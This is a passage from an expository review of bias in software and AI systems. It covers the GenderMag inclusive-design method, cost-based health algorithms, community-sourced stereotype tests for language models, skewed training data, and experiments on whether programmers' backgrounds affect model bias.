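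Outsiders can also expose a default. In another chapter, Grundy and colleagues report that the developers of a cancer-risk tool did not realise it was a poor fit for the way people talk with a doctor until clinics tried the first version. Clinicians needed separate panels so that they could follow the conversation without paging back and forth. The developers also learned from the trial that showing a high-risk result in the same way as any other could frighten a patient. A colleague with clinical experience might have raised both points earlier, but the team found them without one.

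### How GenderMag works

GenderMag (Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier) helps a team look for such faults when its members all use the product the same way. *GenderMag* (Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) bases the method on research into five problem-solving styles that vary from person to person and differ on average between men and women. Personas, or imaginary users, represent these styles. Abby, later renamed Abi, has the styles more common among women, Tim has those more common among men, and Pat has a mixture.

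| Style | Abi | Tim | A possible fault in the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Uses technology to get something done | Enjoys technology for its own sake | Abi wants an appointment and skips an optional feature she needs |
| Information processing | Gathers fairly complete information first | Follows the first promising lead | Tim answers before the recording has finished the question |
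| Confidence with unfamiliar technology | Lower than her peers' | Higher than his peers' | When the assistant mishears her, Abi blames herself |
| Attitude to risk | Avoids features that may waste her time | Tries them | Abi hangs up because nobody has told her how long the call takes |
| Learning | Prefers step-by-step guidance | Tinkers, sometimes too much | Only callers who press keys at random learn that one of them repeats the question |

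The team can change a persona's age, job and background to match its customers, but not the five styles. It picks a task and breaks it into subgoals and actions. For each subgoal, the team asks whether Abi would have thought of it as a step towards her goal. For each action, it asks whether she would know what to do and, afterwards, whether she would know she had done the right thing. The team answers yes, no or maybe, and says which style explains the answer. A problem linked to one of the styles counts as an inclusivity fault.

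This label is a prediction about users, and individuals often fit neither extreme. *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* (Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the styles of 20 academics and graduate students. Only one matched Abi in all five styles, and only two matched Tim in all five.

### What teams found and fixed

*Finding Gender-Inclusiveness Software Issues with GenderMag* (Burnett, Peters and colleagues, 2016) describes four teams at a US state agency and two technology companies as they checked their own software. The teams found problems in 55 of the 99 subgoals and actions they examined, and linked 25 of them to a problem-solving style. One company team fixed three problems within two weeks, and the other persuaded the software's original designers to fix three. The agency teams thought four problems were worth pursuing, but their software was about ten years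 old and hard to change.

Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested whether such repairs help. Two researchers who had never used GenderMag examined Microsoft Academic, a search engine for scholarly papers, and found ten problems. For example, a set of filters looked like a chart, and nothing confirmed that a filter was on. The team redesigned the parts affected by six of the problems, then gave ten people the old version and ten the new one. The number of times someone got stuck fell from 13 to 6. Women got stuck twice as often as men with the old version, and the gap disappeared with the new one.

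A single repair accounted for four of the seven avoided failures. The researchers had designed it mainly for users like Tim, but it also helped people with Abi's styles. The method had therefore identified a real problem but was partly wrong about whom it affected. Walkthroughs of this general kind also miss 30 to 70 per cent of problems, according to research that Vorvoreanu and colleagues cite.

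*GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women* (Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test, conducted at Google on a feature that lets programmers edit a colleague's code while reviewing it. A GenderMag session in 2019 suggested that women would be less likely than men to discover the feature, and five years of usage logs from tens of thousands of employees confirmed this. After Google redesigned the feature, women and men were equally likely to discover it at any given time, and both were 2.4 times as likely to do so as men had been before.

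This result matters because researchers at Oregon State University, where GenderMag originated, had done nearly all the earlier evaluations. However, the Google team was rewriting the tool's whole interface at the time, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement.

### Can a uniform team find these faults?

One of the company teams that Burnett and colleagues observed was two men. The woman who had argued for trying GenderMag could not attend the session. Neither man was a usability specialist, and one had said their product, a tool for choosing machine-learning algorithms, had a "simple interface". Working through it as the GenderMag persona Abby, they found 14 problems and linked five to her attitude to risk or her reluctance to tinker. The same man then called the product "an unmitigated disaster" from Abby's point of view.

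The two men might have found some of these problems without Abby. In a small comparison in the original GenderMag paper, ten usability professionals, working alone, reviewed a game that teaches people to debug code. Five used GenderMag with Abby, and five used an ordinary walkthrough with Tim. Both groups found about the same number of problems, but of different kinds. Fear of trying an idea made up 24 per cent of the problems found for Abby and 12 per cent of those found for Tim. Changing code without testing it first made up none of Abby's and 25 per cent of Tim's.

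The method therefore seems to have directed evaluators' attention without making them find more. Women talked more than men about Abby's reluctance to tinker. Burnett and colleagues saw little other difference between male and female evaluators, though with only four women and six men, they could have missed one.

Belonging to a group did not guarantee insight into it either. A woman developer at the state agency found it hard to imagine being Abby and wanted to tell her, "It's okay to click something!" At one of the companies, a man doubted that anybody blamed themselves when software failed. He asked his wife, who said she did.

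These results count against the strong claim that a team needs a member of the affected group to notice a design fault. They do not show that a method can replace diversity, because nobody compared a uniform team using GenderMag with a mixed team working without it. The two men also relied indirectly on other people's differences, through decades of research on how men and women use software.

### GenderMag and AI products

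*"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025) describes work with three teams of developers who later applied the method to what their AI products show users. The products were an AI that plays a board game, a frost-warning tool for wine growers and an irrigation planner. The teams found 83 faults and fixed 47. The most common kind, with 27 cases, was output that Abi would struggle to interpret. In the irrigation planner, a click sometimes produced no visible change, and the team expected a user with Abi's low confidence to think she had done something wrong.

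One or two researchers took part in each fault-finding session, so they may have helped the teams find some of the 83 faults. To save time, all three teams used only Abi, so they probably missed faults that affect people like Tim.

*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) reports an experiment that tested the game's revised explanations with 69 people who had no formal background in AI. People who saw the new version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better than those who saw the old one. The difference between men and women also shrank. But the new version did not make people significantly better at predicting the AI's next move.

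In the first six sessions, the teams found 66 faults but never considered that a user might not believe the AI. They missed this possibility even though they used a persona and had some variety in their members. Each team included both men and women, and three of the frost-warning team's six members were natural scientists.

When Anderson and colleagues asked how to adapt GenderMag to AI, the game team said that with ordinary software either the user or the interface is at fault, but an AI can also be wrong. The researchers changed the walkthrough to cover what Abi would do if she believed the output and what she would do if she doubted it. The frost-warning team then discovered that its product gave growers who doubted its output nothing to do next. One member said, "The assumption is that you believe me."

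### Differences nobody has described

A persona can remind a team only of differences that somebody has already described. Abi's five styles do not include a stammer, so a bank team could walk her through every question without noticing that the line closes after four seconds.

*From GenderMag to InclusiveMag* (Mendez, Letaw and colleagues, 2019) sets out a general procedure for building methods like GenderMag, and eight teams applied the procedure to eight under-served populations. *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag* (2026) presents a single tool that supports many of the resulting methods. But someone still has to choose a population and study it before a persona can represent it.

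A colleague or test user can reveal a problem that nobody has studied. *Engineering Gender-Inclusivity into Software* (2019) studied ten software teams, some of which combined the two approaches by using the five styles to recruit people for user tests. Personas can also lead to stereotyping. After one company's first session with the Abby persona, a colleague overheard men say they had learned what "women are like". Burnett and colleagues added the Pat personas partly to discourage this.

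### Developers with disabilities

Hearing-impaired staff helped test the Brazilian sign-language translator, but researchers have seldom studied what disabled developers contribute to product teams. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites a review by Rocha and colleagues that found only 39 papers from 2013 to 2023 on disabled members of software teams. Of these, 11 discussed inclusion in depth, and visual impairment received most of the attention.

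Some of the most detailed accounts come from Pandey and colleagues, who ran two interview studies with 23 and 18 visually impaired programmers and read posts from a mailing list. One programmer persuaded his team to build an Android app with tools that worked better with his screen reader. Another told colleagues to give every button and box a descriptive name in the code before they sent it to him. Several questioned designers closely because the designers often left out essential details when describing a screen. These contributions affected how the teams worked, but the chapter does not include a count of the faults they removed for customers.

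Sighted colleagues had often not noticed the obstacles. Many layout tools need a mouse, and some design documents were pictures that a screen reader could not interpret. *Challenges and Enablers* (2025) found a similar difference in perception in a survey of remote software teams. Respondents generally thought communication was inclusive, and only those with disabilities reported neutral or negative experiences.

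Some blind programmers joined projects whose interface did not work with a screen reader. They could not operate the product independently, so they could not discover its faults by using it. Repairing old code could require approval from senior managers, and a newcomer who asked for it risked making colleagues doubt her ability. Pandey and colleagues report that managers weighed the time the repair would take against the programmer's lost productivity, but their account of that decision does not include the benefit to blind customers.

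## Historical and societal bias in accurate data

A bank could fix every fault in its loan assistant's interface and still turn away people who would have repaid. The model learns from branch managers' past decisions, which include refusals of solvent applicants from one district. The records are complete, and every file has the correct name, date and decision, but a model that reproduces those decisions will also refuse solvent applicants from that district.

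Historical bias can come from software as well as people. De Souza Santos and colleagues count discriminatory practices embedded in older systems as one source. If a bank trains a new model on its old program's decisions, for example, the model may repeat any discrimination in those decisions.

Societal bias comes from present norms, so it can enter a system without old records. For example, the bank could write its preference for unbroken full-time work directly into its software.

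To tell historical bias from societal bias, a team can ask whether newer records would be fairer. If the managers became fairer five years ago, the bank can discard the older decisions. If the norm persists, last month's records will reflect it too. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, do not make this distinction. They use "historical bias" for any case in which the world as it is or was leads a model to unwanted results, even with perfect measurement and sampling. One of their examples is image searches for "CEO". Women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results with 5 per cent women would have been accurate, but Google chose to show more.

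### Why more of the same data does not help

Suresh and Guttag describe two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and rarely recommends women. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because the model learns from human assessors' ratings, and the new ratings come from the same kind of assessor.

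Suppose 60% of a bank's loan applicants would repay, both in one district and elsewhere, but managers approved only 40% of applicants in that district. With 1,000 records from the district, a model's estimate of the approval rate will usually fall within three percentage points of 40%, and with 100,000 records, within 0.3 points. The extra records make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the 60% who would repay.

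### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

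The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. The programme was meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year. The scores predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had subsequent medical costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

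Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two equally ill patients will cost $10,000 and $8,200, and a programme admits anyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. Even if the algorithm predicts both costs perfectly, the programme will admit only the first patient. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

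To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The swaps relied on actual illness, which nobody knows when the score is calculated, so 46.5 per cent is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

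The case combines historical and societal bias. The claims reflected past differences in care, which is historical bias. The industry's current norm of treating spending as a measure of need is a source of societal bias. For example, a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used algorithms measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Newer claims would have shown the same pattern because access to care remained unequal.

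More claims data did not remove the bias either. When Obermeyer and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients, about 75 times as many as in the hospital sample. Black patients still had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The change was a trial, and the researchers hoped to include it in a later version of the product.

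Giving such a model more variables can even do harm. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) trained two models to predict cost from a synthetic copy of the hospital data, one with 150 variables and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reveal who tends to receive less care.

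Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved more generally that a linear model predicts the true outcome better without a variable if, among people who are alike on the other variables, that variable rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one. A team can calculate the variable's link with the recorded outcome, but usually has to judge its link with the true outcome from knowledge of the field.

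### What someone needed to know

Several kinds of knowledge contributed to the diagnosis.

| Knowledge | What it contributes | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Chronic conditions, blood pressure and laboratory results offer a check on need that bills do not | Doctors and nurses |
| Economics | Spending depends on access and incentives as well as illness | Health economists |
| Patients' lives | Insured people may still go without care because they lack transport, cannot leave work or children, or distrust doctors | Patients, and researchers who have studied them |
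| Statistics | The telling comparison is between groups with the same score | Data scientists |

It would be hard to fill in the first three rows using only what a machine learning course teaches. The authors worked in emergency medicine, public health, health policy and a business school, so the case fits the claim that mixing disciplines helps expose historical and societal bias. Experience may have helped too, but the paper's account of patients' lives rests on published research, and the paper does not mention a patient who raised the problem.

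However, the people who found the bias were outsiders who had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. They also had access, rare for outside researchers, to the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, and to data on the patients' later health. Their success does not show that the manufacturer's team lacked diversity or medical knowledge, because their paper does not describe that team. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how far unequal access to care would affect a cost-based target, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect too little treatment. This is a plausible conjecture, but nobody had interviewed the people involved.

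The hospital's doctors hardly corrected the problem, although they had medical training and could see patients' records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 per cent if doctors had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if they had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level. Doctors who consider patients one at a time have little chance of seeing a pattern across 50,000 people.

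A standard check probably could not have replaced the mix of experts. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured variable. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has teams ask a better question, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Any engineer can ask this, but answering it requires knowledge of health care.

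Software can also help detect bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure that showed a significant difference between Black and White high-risk patients when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the differences were significant for both targets, so the measure alone could not show that either target was fair. Someone also had to propose chronic conditions as an alternative target and decide to compare patients by race.

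### What practitioners say about domain experts

Some developers already rely on specialists for this kind of knowledge. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2024), in *What Do AI/ML Practitioners Think About AI/ML Bias?*, interviewed 22 AI practitioners, 13 of them in Australia. Seven said that domain experts, who know the field where the system will be used, are important for reducing bias. One engineer with no medical background, whose team consulted doctors and professors, said that "some factors or features I never thought about could cause bias".

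But he also said that the team asked them "if we have any doubts". That works when an engineer already suspects a problem. An engineer who regards cost as an obvious measure of need will have no doubts, and so won't ask the doctor. An expert who attends the meeting where the team chooses its target can raise concerns without being asked.

Eight participants mentioned colleagues such as lawyers, senior engineers and testers, while only two mentioned feedback from users, so these practitioners thought of professional knowledge more readily than lived experience. Eighteen described bias as a problem of unsuitable datasets, often ones that were unbalanced or came from too few places. Someone who sees bias this way may respond to historical bias by collecting more data.

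The interviews are evidence of what practitioners value, but not of what experts find, because the paper doesn't describe a particular bias that an expert caught. The sample may also lean towards people who take the subject seriously. Pant and colleagues recruited only people who had encountered fairness problems at work, according to *Navigating Fairness* (2024), a companion paper based on the same interviews. Three people volunteered after the first appeal, and the other 19 after the researchers offered an A$50 gift card.

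### Stereotypes missing from the test lists

Experience matters more where no profession has written the relevant knowledge down. Language models learn from text that accurately records what people have written, including their prejudices. Researchers test models for these prejudices with lists that pair groups with stereotypical traits. In one test, a model must decide whether "a Punjabi person bought a cake" implies "an alcoholic person bought a cake." It does not, so a model that answers yes has relied on a stereotype.

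Such a test can detect only the stereotypes on its list. Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, argued that existing lists mostly reflected Western views and their authors' outlook. Members of the public could usually only accept or reject the pairs that researchers showed them. Dev and colleagues instead asked students at public universities in four regions of India to write down five to 15 stereotypes they knew.

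The 655 usable responses produced more than 2,000 stereotypes. They covered about 500 terms for groups of people that were missing from two earlier collections, which together covered only 27 such terms. Some of the stereotypes were very local. For example, two students in suburban southern India linked the Mangala caste with barbers, but nobody in the other regions did.

When Dev and colleagues added the new regional stereotypes to the earlier lists, the share of stereotyped answers rose in all four language models they tested, from 7.5 to 16.0 per cent in the most extreme case. But not every such answer reveals prejudice. They point out that "Baniya", the name of a caste, literally means "trader", so a model that links the two may partly be reflecting the word's meaning.

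Students did not always know the stereotypes about their own group. Four students listed "Madrasi" as a label for South Indians, and all four were in the west or north. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest surveys should include people who hear a stereotype from others as well as those it targets.

The sample also had gaps. More than nine in ten respondents were aged 18 to 24, and the survey collected answers in English. Only 6 per cent identified as Scheduled Castes and 4 per cent as Scheduled Tribes, the official categories for some of India's most disadvantaged communities. In the 2011 census, these groups made up about 17 and 9 per cent of the population. Respondents also saw sample stereotypes from earlier research, such as "Jains are vegetarian". *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) warns that examples chosen by researchers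 can carry their assumptions into the data.

Similar collections have followed in Africa. *AfriStereo* (2025) gathered 1,163 stereotypes from three African countries, combining community surveys with expert checks. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) worked with local organisations to interview 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa by telephone, in the respondents' own languages. The Swahili part shares only four group terms with an earlier Swahili resource and adds 168 new ones. The interviewers noticed that translating a stereotype into English often made it less offensive, which a team working only in English could not have known.

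Verma and colleagues tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic available by the end of 2025. On the Kenyan stereotypes in English, the models gave stereotyped answers between 19.1 per cent (GPT-4o) and 36.2 per cent (Gemini 3 Pro) of the time. Rates were higher in the local language than in English in 17 of the paper's 24 comparisons, including every one for Ghana and Nigeria, although Verma and colleagues emphasise that rates were often higher in English. A company that tested only in English would have underestimated the problem in most cases.

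These projects needed both the respondents' experience and the skills of computer scientists and linguists to turn it into a test. The respondents weren't members of a development team, however, so the collections are better evidence for consulting many people than for hiring one. A single Indian engineer would know some of the 2,000 stereotypes, but probably not the one about Mangala barbers. The collections only identify stereotypes, and developers still have to change the models.

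### Which correction is fair?

Even a team that recognises an injustice may disagree on how to correct it. In the health case, Obermeyer and colleagues compared three possible targets. The table shows the share of all costs and illnesses that came from the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
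|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies has a reason to use avoidable costs as the target, while one that wants to reach the sickest patients has a reason to use chronic conditions. Knowing that the original target was unfair to Black patients doesn't rule out either choice.

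Adding race to a model is just as hard to judge in general. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a case in which it helped. Records of family history were less complete for Black participants, and a model without race underestimated their risk. With race included, Black participants made up 74.4 per cent of the higher-risk half, up from 66.1 per cent. But in an example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model that predicted doctors' diagnoses of diabetes still underestimated the true risk even with race and ethnicity included, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A model can learn to adjust for a faulty input, as in the first case, if its target is sound. In the second case the target itself was faulty, so the model had nothing correct to learn from.

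In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) argue that selecting the same share of each group is not always the right remedy, even when injustice caused the difference between the groups. They distinguish two sources of such differences. "Life's bias" affects how far people can develop their potential, for example through better or worse schools. Measurement bias makes their developed abilities look more different than they are.

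The bank's best response depends on this distinction. If 60 in 100 applicants from the district would repay and managers approved only 40, the records understate the applicants' ability to repay, and approving 60 would correct the error. But suppose decades of refusals have kept residents from starting businesses, so that only 40 in 100 could now repay. The cause is still unjust, but approving 60 would leave at least 20 with debts they could not pay. Smaller loans or help starting a business might serve them better.

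The bank may not know which situation it is in, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) discusses the same difficulty in criminal justice, where the authorities record arrests but not every offence. Developers must assume either that the groups are really alike or that the records are accurate, and each assumption calls for a different correction.

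The objection limits what diversity can achieve, but the team's knowledge is still useful. A former branch manager might know that colleagues refused solvent applicants, and a resident might know how many neighbours gave up on opening a shop. Both accounts would help the bank work out which situation it faces. How to share the cost of repairing the harm remains a moral question, and Suresh and Guttag argue that the people affected should help weigh such harms.

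## Training and model bias in skewed data

Collecting more data can correct training bias if the new data comes from the groups that were missing, but it does not correct historical bias. *Racial Bias in Automated Face Classification Models* (2021), a conference abstract from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that models trained on mostly white faces classified other faces poorly and tended to assign racially ambiguous faces to a lower-status group. Models trained on racially diverse faces did not have either problem.

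Training bias can also affect a well-represented group if the data was collected in a way that links the group to an outcome. Suppose the bank takes its examples of repaid loans from city branches and its examples of unpaid loans from a debt-collection office in one rural district. A model trained on this data will learn to predict that rural callers won't repay, even if they repay as often as city callers.

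Developers disagree about what makes a good sample. For the bachelor's thesis *Who Cares About Fairness*, Biedma Nunez (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners from 16 countries while they explored medical datasets with planted problems. One wanted every group equally represented. Others, with longer experience in industry, wanted the data to match the setting where people would use the system. If one in ten of the bank's callers is rural, 1,000 recordings would include 500 rural speakers on the first view and 100 on the second. The second sample describes the callers accurately but gives the recogniser much less rural speech to learn from.

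### Happy white faces and sad Black faces

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar report three online experiments with 769 participants that tested whether ordinary people notice skewed data when they see it. Participants saw a prototype of an AI system that classifies facial expressions and pictures from its training data, then said whether they thought the system treated every racial group equally.

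In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. In the second, some participants saw only white faces in both categories. White people made up most of the sample in both experiments, so for the third the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* lists its five conditions:

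- happy white faces and sad Black faces
- happy Black faces and sad white faces
- white faces only
- Black faces only
- no link between race and emotion

Across the three experiments, most participants reported no bias. Participants suspected bias mainly when the system performed badly, for example when it misread Black people's expressions but classified white people's correctly. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to see racial bias, though they often saw it only when the unhappy faces were Black.

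That last detail limits what the result can show about diversity. Data that pairs Black faces with happiness and white faces with sadness links race to emotion just as strongly, and data with only white faces leaves Black users out altogether, but the published summaries report no similar advantage for Black participants in either condition. Black participants may have reacted more to an unflattering picture of their own group than to a statistical pattern. If so, a colleague from an affected group might notice an insulting association in the data but miss the group's absence from it.

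The abstract and the university's account give no effect sizes, so a reader cannot tell how large the difference between Black and white participants was. The groups were probably small too. If a third of the 769 participants took part in the last experiment, each combination of race and condition had about 25 people.

In *PSU study*, Rogers quotes Sundar as explaining the general failure by saying that participants thought the system was doing its job of telling happy faces from sad ones, and didn't think about the race of the people in the pictures. Sundar attributes this to the "machine heuristic", a belief that machines are objective and neutral. Even when the system misread a smiling Black person, many participants considered it a one-time failure.

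In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, participants expected a system to be fairer and trusted it more when cues indicated that its training data or the people who labelled the data were racially diverse. A company could therefore gain trust by advertising a diverse team even if its product were no fairer, so users' trust is poor evidence that diversity has reduced bias.

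### Engineers looking at photographs

Studies of laypeople can show that people miss a visible skew in training data, but not how often developers miss one. Developers know that a model may pick up any regularity in its examples, and they can count faces by group in a few minutes if someone has labelled them. But they may also have a deadline, and may never open most of the images.

For her doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) gave 23 machine-learning engineers, students and managers a brief from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect customers' faces and eventually recognise repeat offenders. Boyd also gave the participants 171 photographs, chosen so that 89 per cent appeared to show white people and 71 per cent appeared to show men. She asked them to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned the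 work.

Eleven of the participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, a document explaining where a dataset comes from and what it contains. The datasheet described the source of the photographs as heavily male and white. Boyd recorded when each participant first raised an ethical issue of any kind.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
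| In the interview, before a question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The one person who never raised an issue had a datasheet but didn't read it. The results favour datasheets, but with so few people, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The gap nearly disappears for biased training data, which five of the 11 people with a datasheet and four of the 12 without one mentioned while they worked.

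Two-thirds of the engineers without a datasheet looked at the photographs and the brief and said nothing about ethics until the interview, although all of them could name an issue by the end. Some had perhaps noticed one earlier and thought it irrelevant to the task. They were probably more alert than usual because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd.

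Boyd did not ask about race or gender because the question might have hinted at what she was studying. No participant was Black, and three appeared to be women. Her study shows that engineers can overlook a skew or keep quiet about it, but it does not show whether a more diverse group would have done better.

Biedma Nunez compared practitioners by background and found that those without a computing background tended to explore the data differently. One, trained in industrial design, would have started by "talking to people rather than looking at the data", to learn how they already used such systems. This could reveal that the data leaves somebody out. But the evidence is thin, since only six of the thesis's 30 participants were women and one quotation does not establish that designers find more problems.

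Software that explains a model's decisions may not be a good substitute for a sharp-eyed colleague. As the title of *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) indicates, explanations may not help much in detecting a misleading signal that nobody already suspects. The paper reports a test in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, judged whether a classifier of dog breeds was reliable enough to release. The researchers warned only some of them that the classifier might rely on a misleading signal, such as a background that happens to accompany one breed.

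### The experiment with 400 programmers

Noticing a skew in the data helps little if the programmer cannot correct it. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) ran the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Biased Programmers?*. They asked about 400 programmers to each build a model that predicts people's mathematics scores from the biographical details on a job application. Each model then made predictions for 20,000 new people, for a total of about 8.2 million predictions.

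Mathematics suited the experiment because the researchers had real test results from an international survey of adult skills. A typical hiring study has to rely on managers' ratings, which may be biased, but here the researchers could compare every prediction with a test score. They also had the models assess pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender, so any difference between the two assessments came from how the model treated gender.

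The researchers randomly assigned the programmers to four groups:

- The control group received skewed training data.
- A second group received data without the skew.
- A third received the skewed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth received the skewed data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample.

The registered plan by Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) uses a skewed "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit gender stereotypes about mathematical ability. Suppose that men and women in the population both average 250 points, but the men in the sample average 270 and the women 230. Even though the records are accurate, a model trained on them that uses gender will predict a gap of up to 40 points that doesn't exist in the population.

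Programmers had a reason to correct for the skewed data because the researchers scored the programmers' models on a representative sample, and students' homework grades depended on accuracy. Within each of the four groups, the researchers also varied the incentives, such as the accuracy a student needed to pass.

Cowgill and colleagues found that skewed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from programmers working longer and responding more strongly to incentives, probably because an extra hour improved their results more. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, summarised a talk by Cowgill as showing that both biased data and biased programmers affected the outcomes. In that account, the programmers contributed through effort and incentives rather than prejudice.

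The experiment does not settle whether hiring a varied team is less useful than buying better data. The researchers chose the data and supplied the representative sample before the programmers started, whereas a real team must first realise that it needs such a sample. A colleague's background might matter most at that point, as it may have done for the team that added people with vitiligo to its images.

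### Whether the programmers' backgrounds mattered

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code. They also found none for programmers who showed little implicit bias on a test of how strongly people associate gender with careers.

This is the most direct evidence against the idea that a programmer from a disadvantaged group will build a fairer model alone, but it is limited. The four-page summary gives no estimates or margins of error for these comparisons, so a modest difference can't be ruled out. About 5 per cent of the programmers were Black or Latino, some 20 people across four groups. The "minority" category must have been largely East Asian and Indian programmers, who made up 52 and 15 per cent of the sample.

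Most participants were early in their careers. About 80 per cent came from a university machine-learning bootcamp and averaged 1.2 years of work experience, although 31 per cent of this group had already worked as software engineers at a well-known company. The researchers had planned to include 200 freelancers but recruited 60.

The study measured bias in the finished model, so the results would look the same whether a woman noticed nothing or suspected the sample but did not know how to correct it. Personal experience is also less useful for spotting bias in a table of numbers than in a row of sad Black faces, because a woman who is good at mathematics cannot tell from her own life that a dataset contains too few women like her.

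The programmers' backgrounds did matter in another way, because prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men's models were especially likely to be wrong about the same people. The public part of the registered plan includes a comparison of men with other programmers, but not correlated errors or averaging. The researchers may have looked for this pattern only later, which would make repeating the experiment more valuable.

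VentureBeat first covered the study under a headline that singled out white men, and that wording remains in the article's web address. The outlet later changed the headline and text, saying it had misinterpreted the findings. According to the corrected article, individuals were all more or less equally biased. The article still concludes that more diverse teams "will reduce the chance for compounding biases", but a finding about correlated errors doesn't support a claim that strong.

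### What averaging two models can correct

Cowgill and colleagues simulated teams by averaging the predictions of programmers who had worked alone. Averages across genders were more accurate than averages of two men's predictions.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely errors scatter. Suppose two models' errors, A and B, each have variance v and a correlation of r, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The error of the average prediction is (A + B)/2, and its variance is

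Var((A + B)/2) = (v + v + 2rv)/4 = v(1 + r)/2.

The average of n models has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where v is the variance of each model and r is the correlation between any two. For two models with v = 100, the variance is 90 when r = 0.8 and 70 when r = 0.4. Adding models never lowers the variance below rv, so a hundred models with a correlation of 0.8 would do worse than two with a correlation of 0.4.

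Averaging two models' predictions does not remove an error they share, just as averaging guesses does not correct for their being anchored on the same prototype. Suppose each model underestimates women's scores by six points on average, in addition to its scattered errors. The average of their predictions will also be six points too low.

| Prediction | Variance of the scattered errors | Typical scattered error | Average underestimate for women |
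|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 10.0 points | 6 points |
| Two models, r = 0.8 | 90 | 9.5 points | 6 points |
| Two models, r = 0.4 | 70 | 8.4 points | 6 points |
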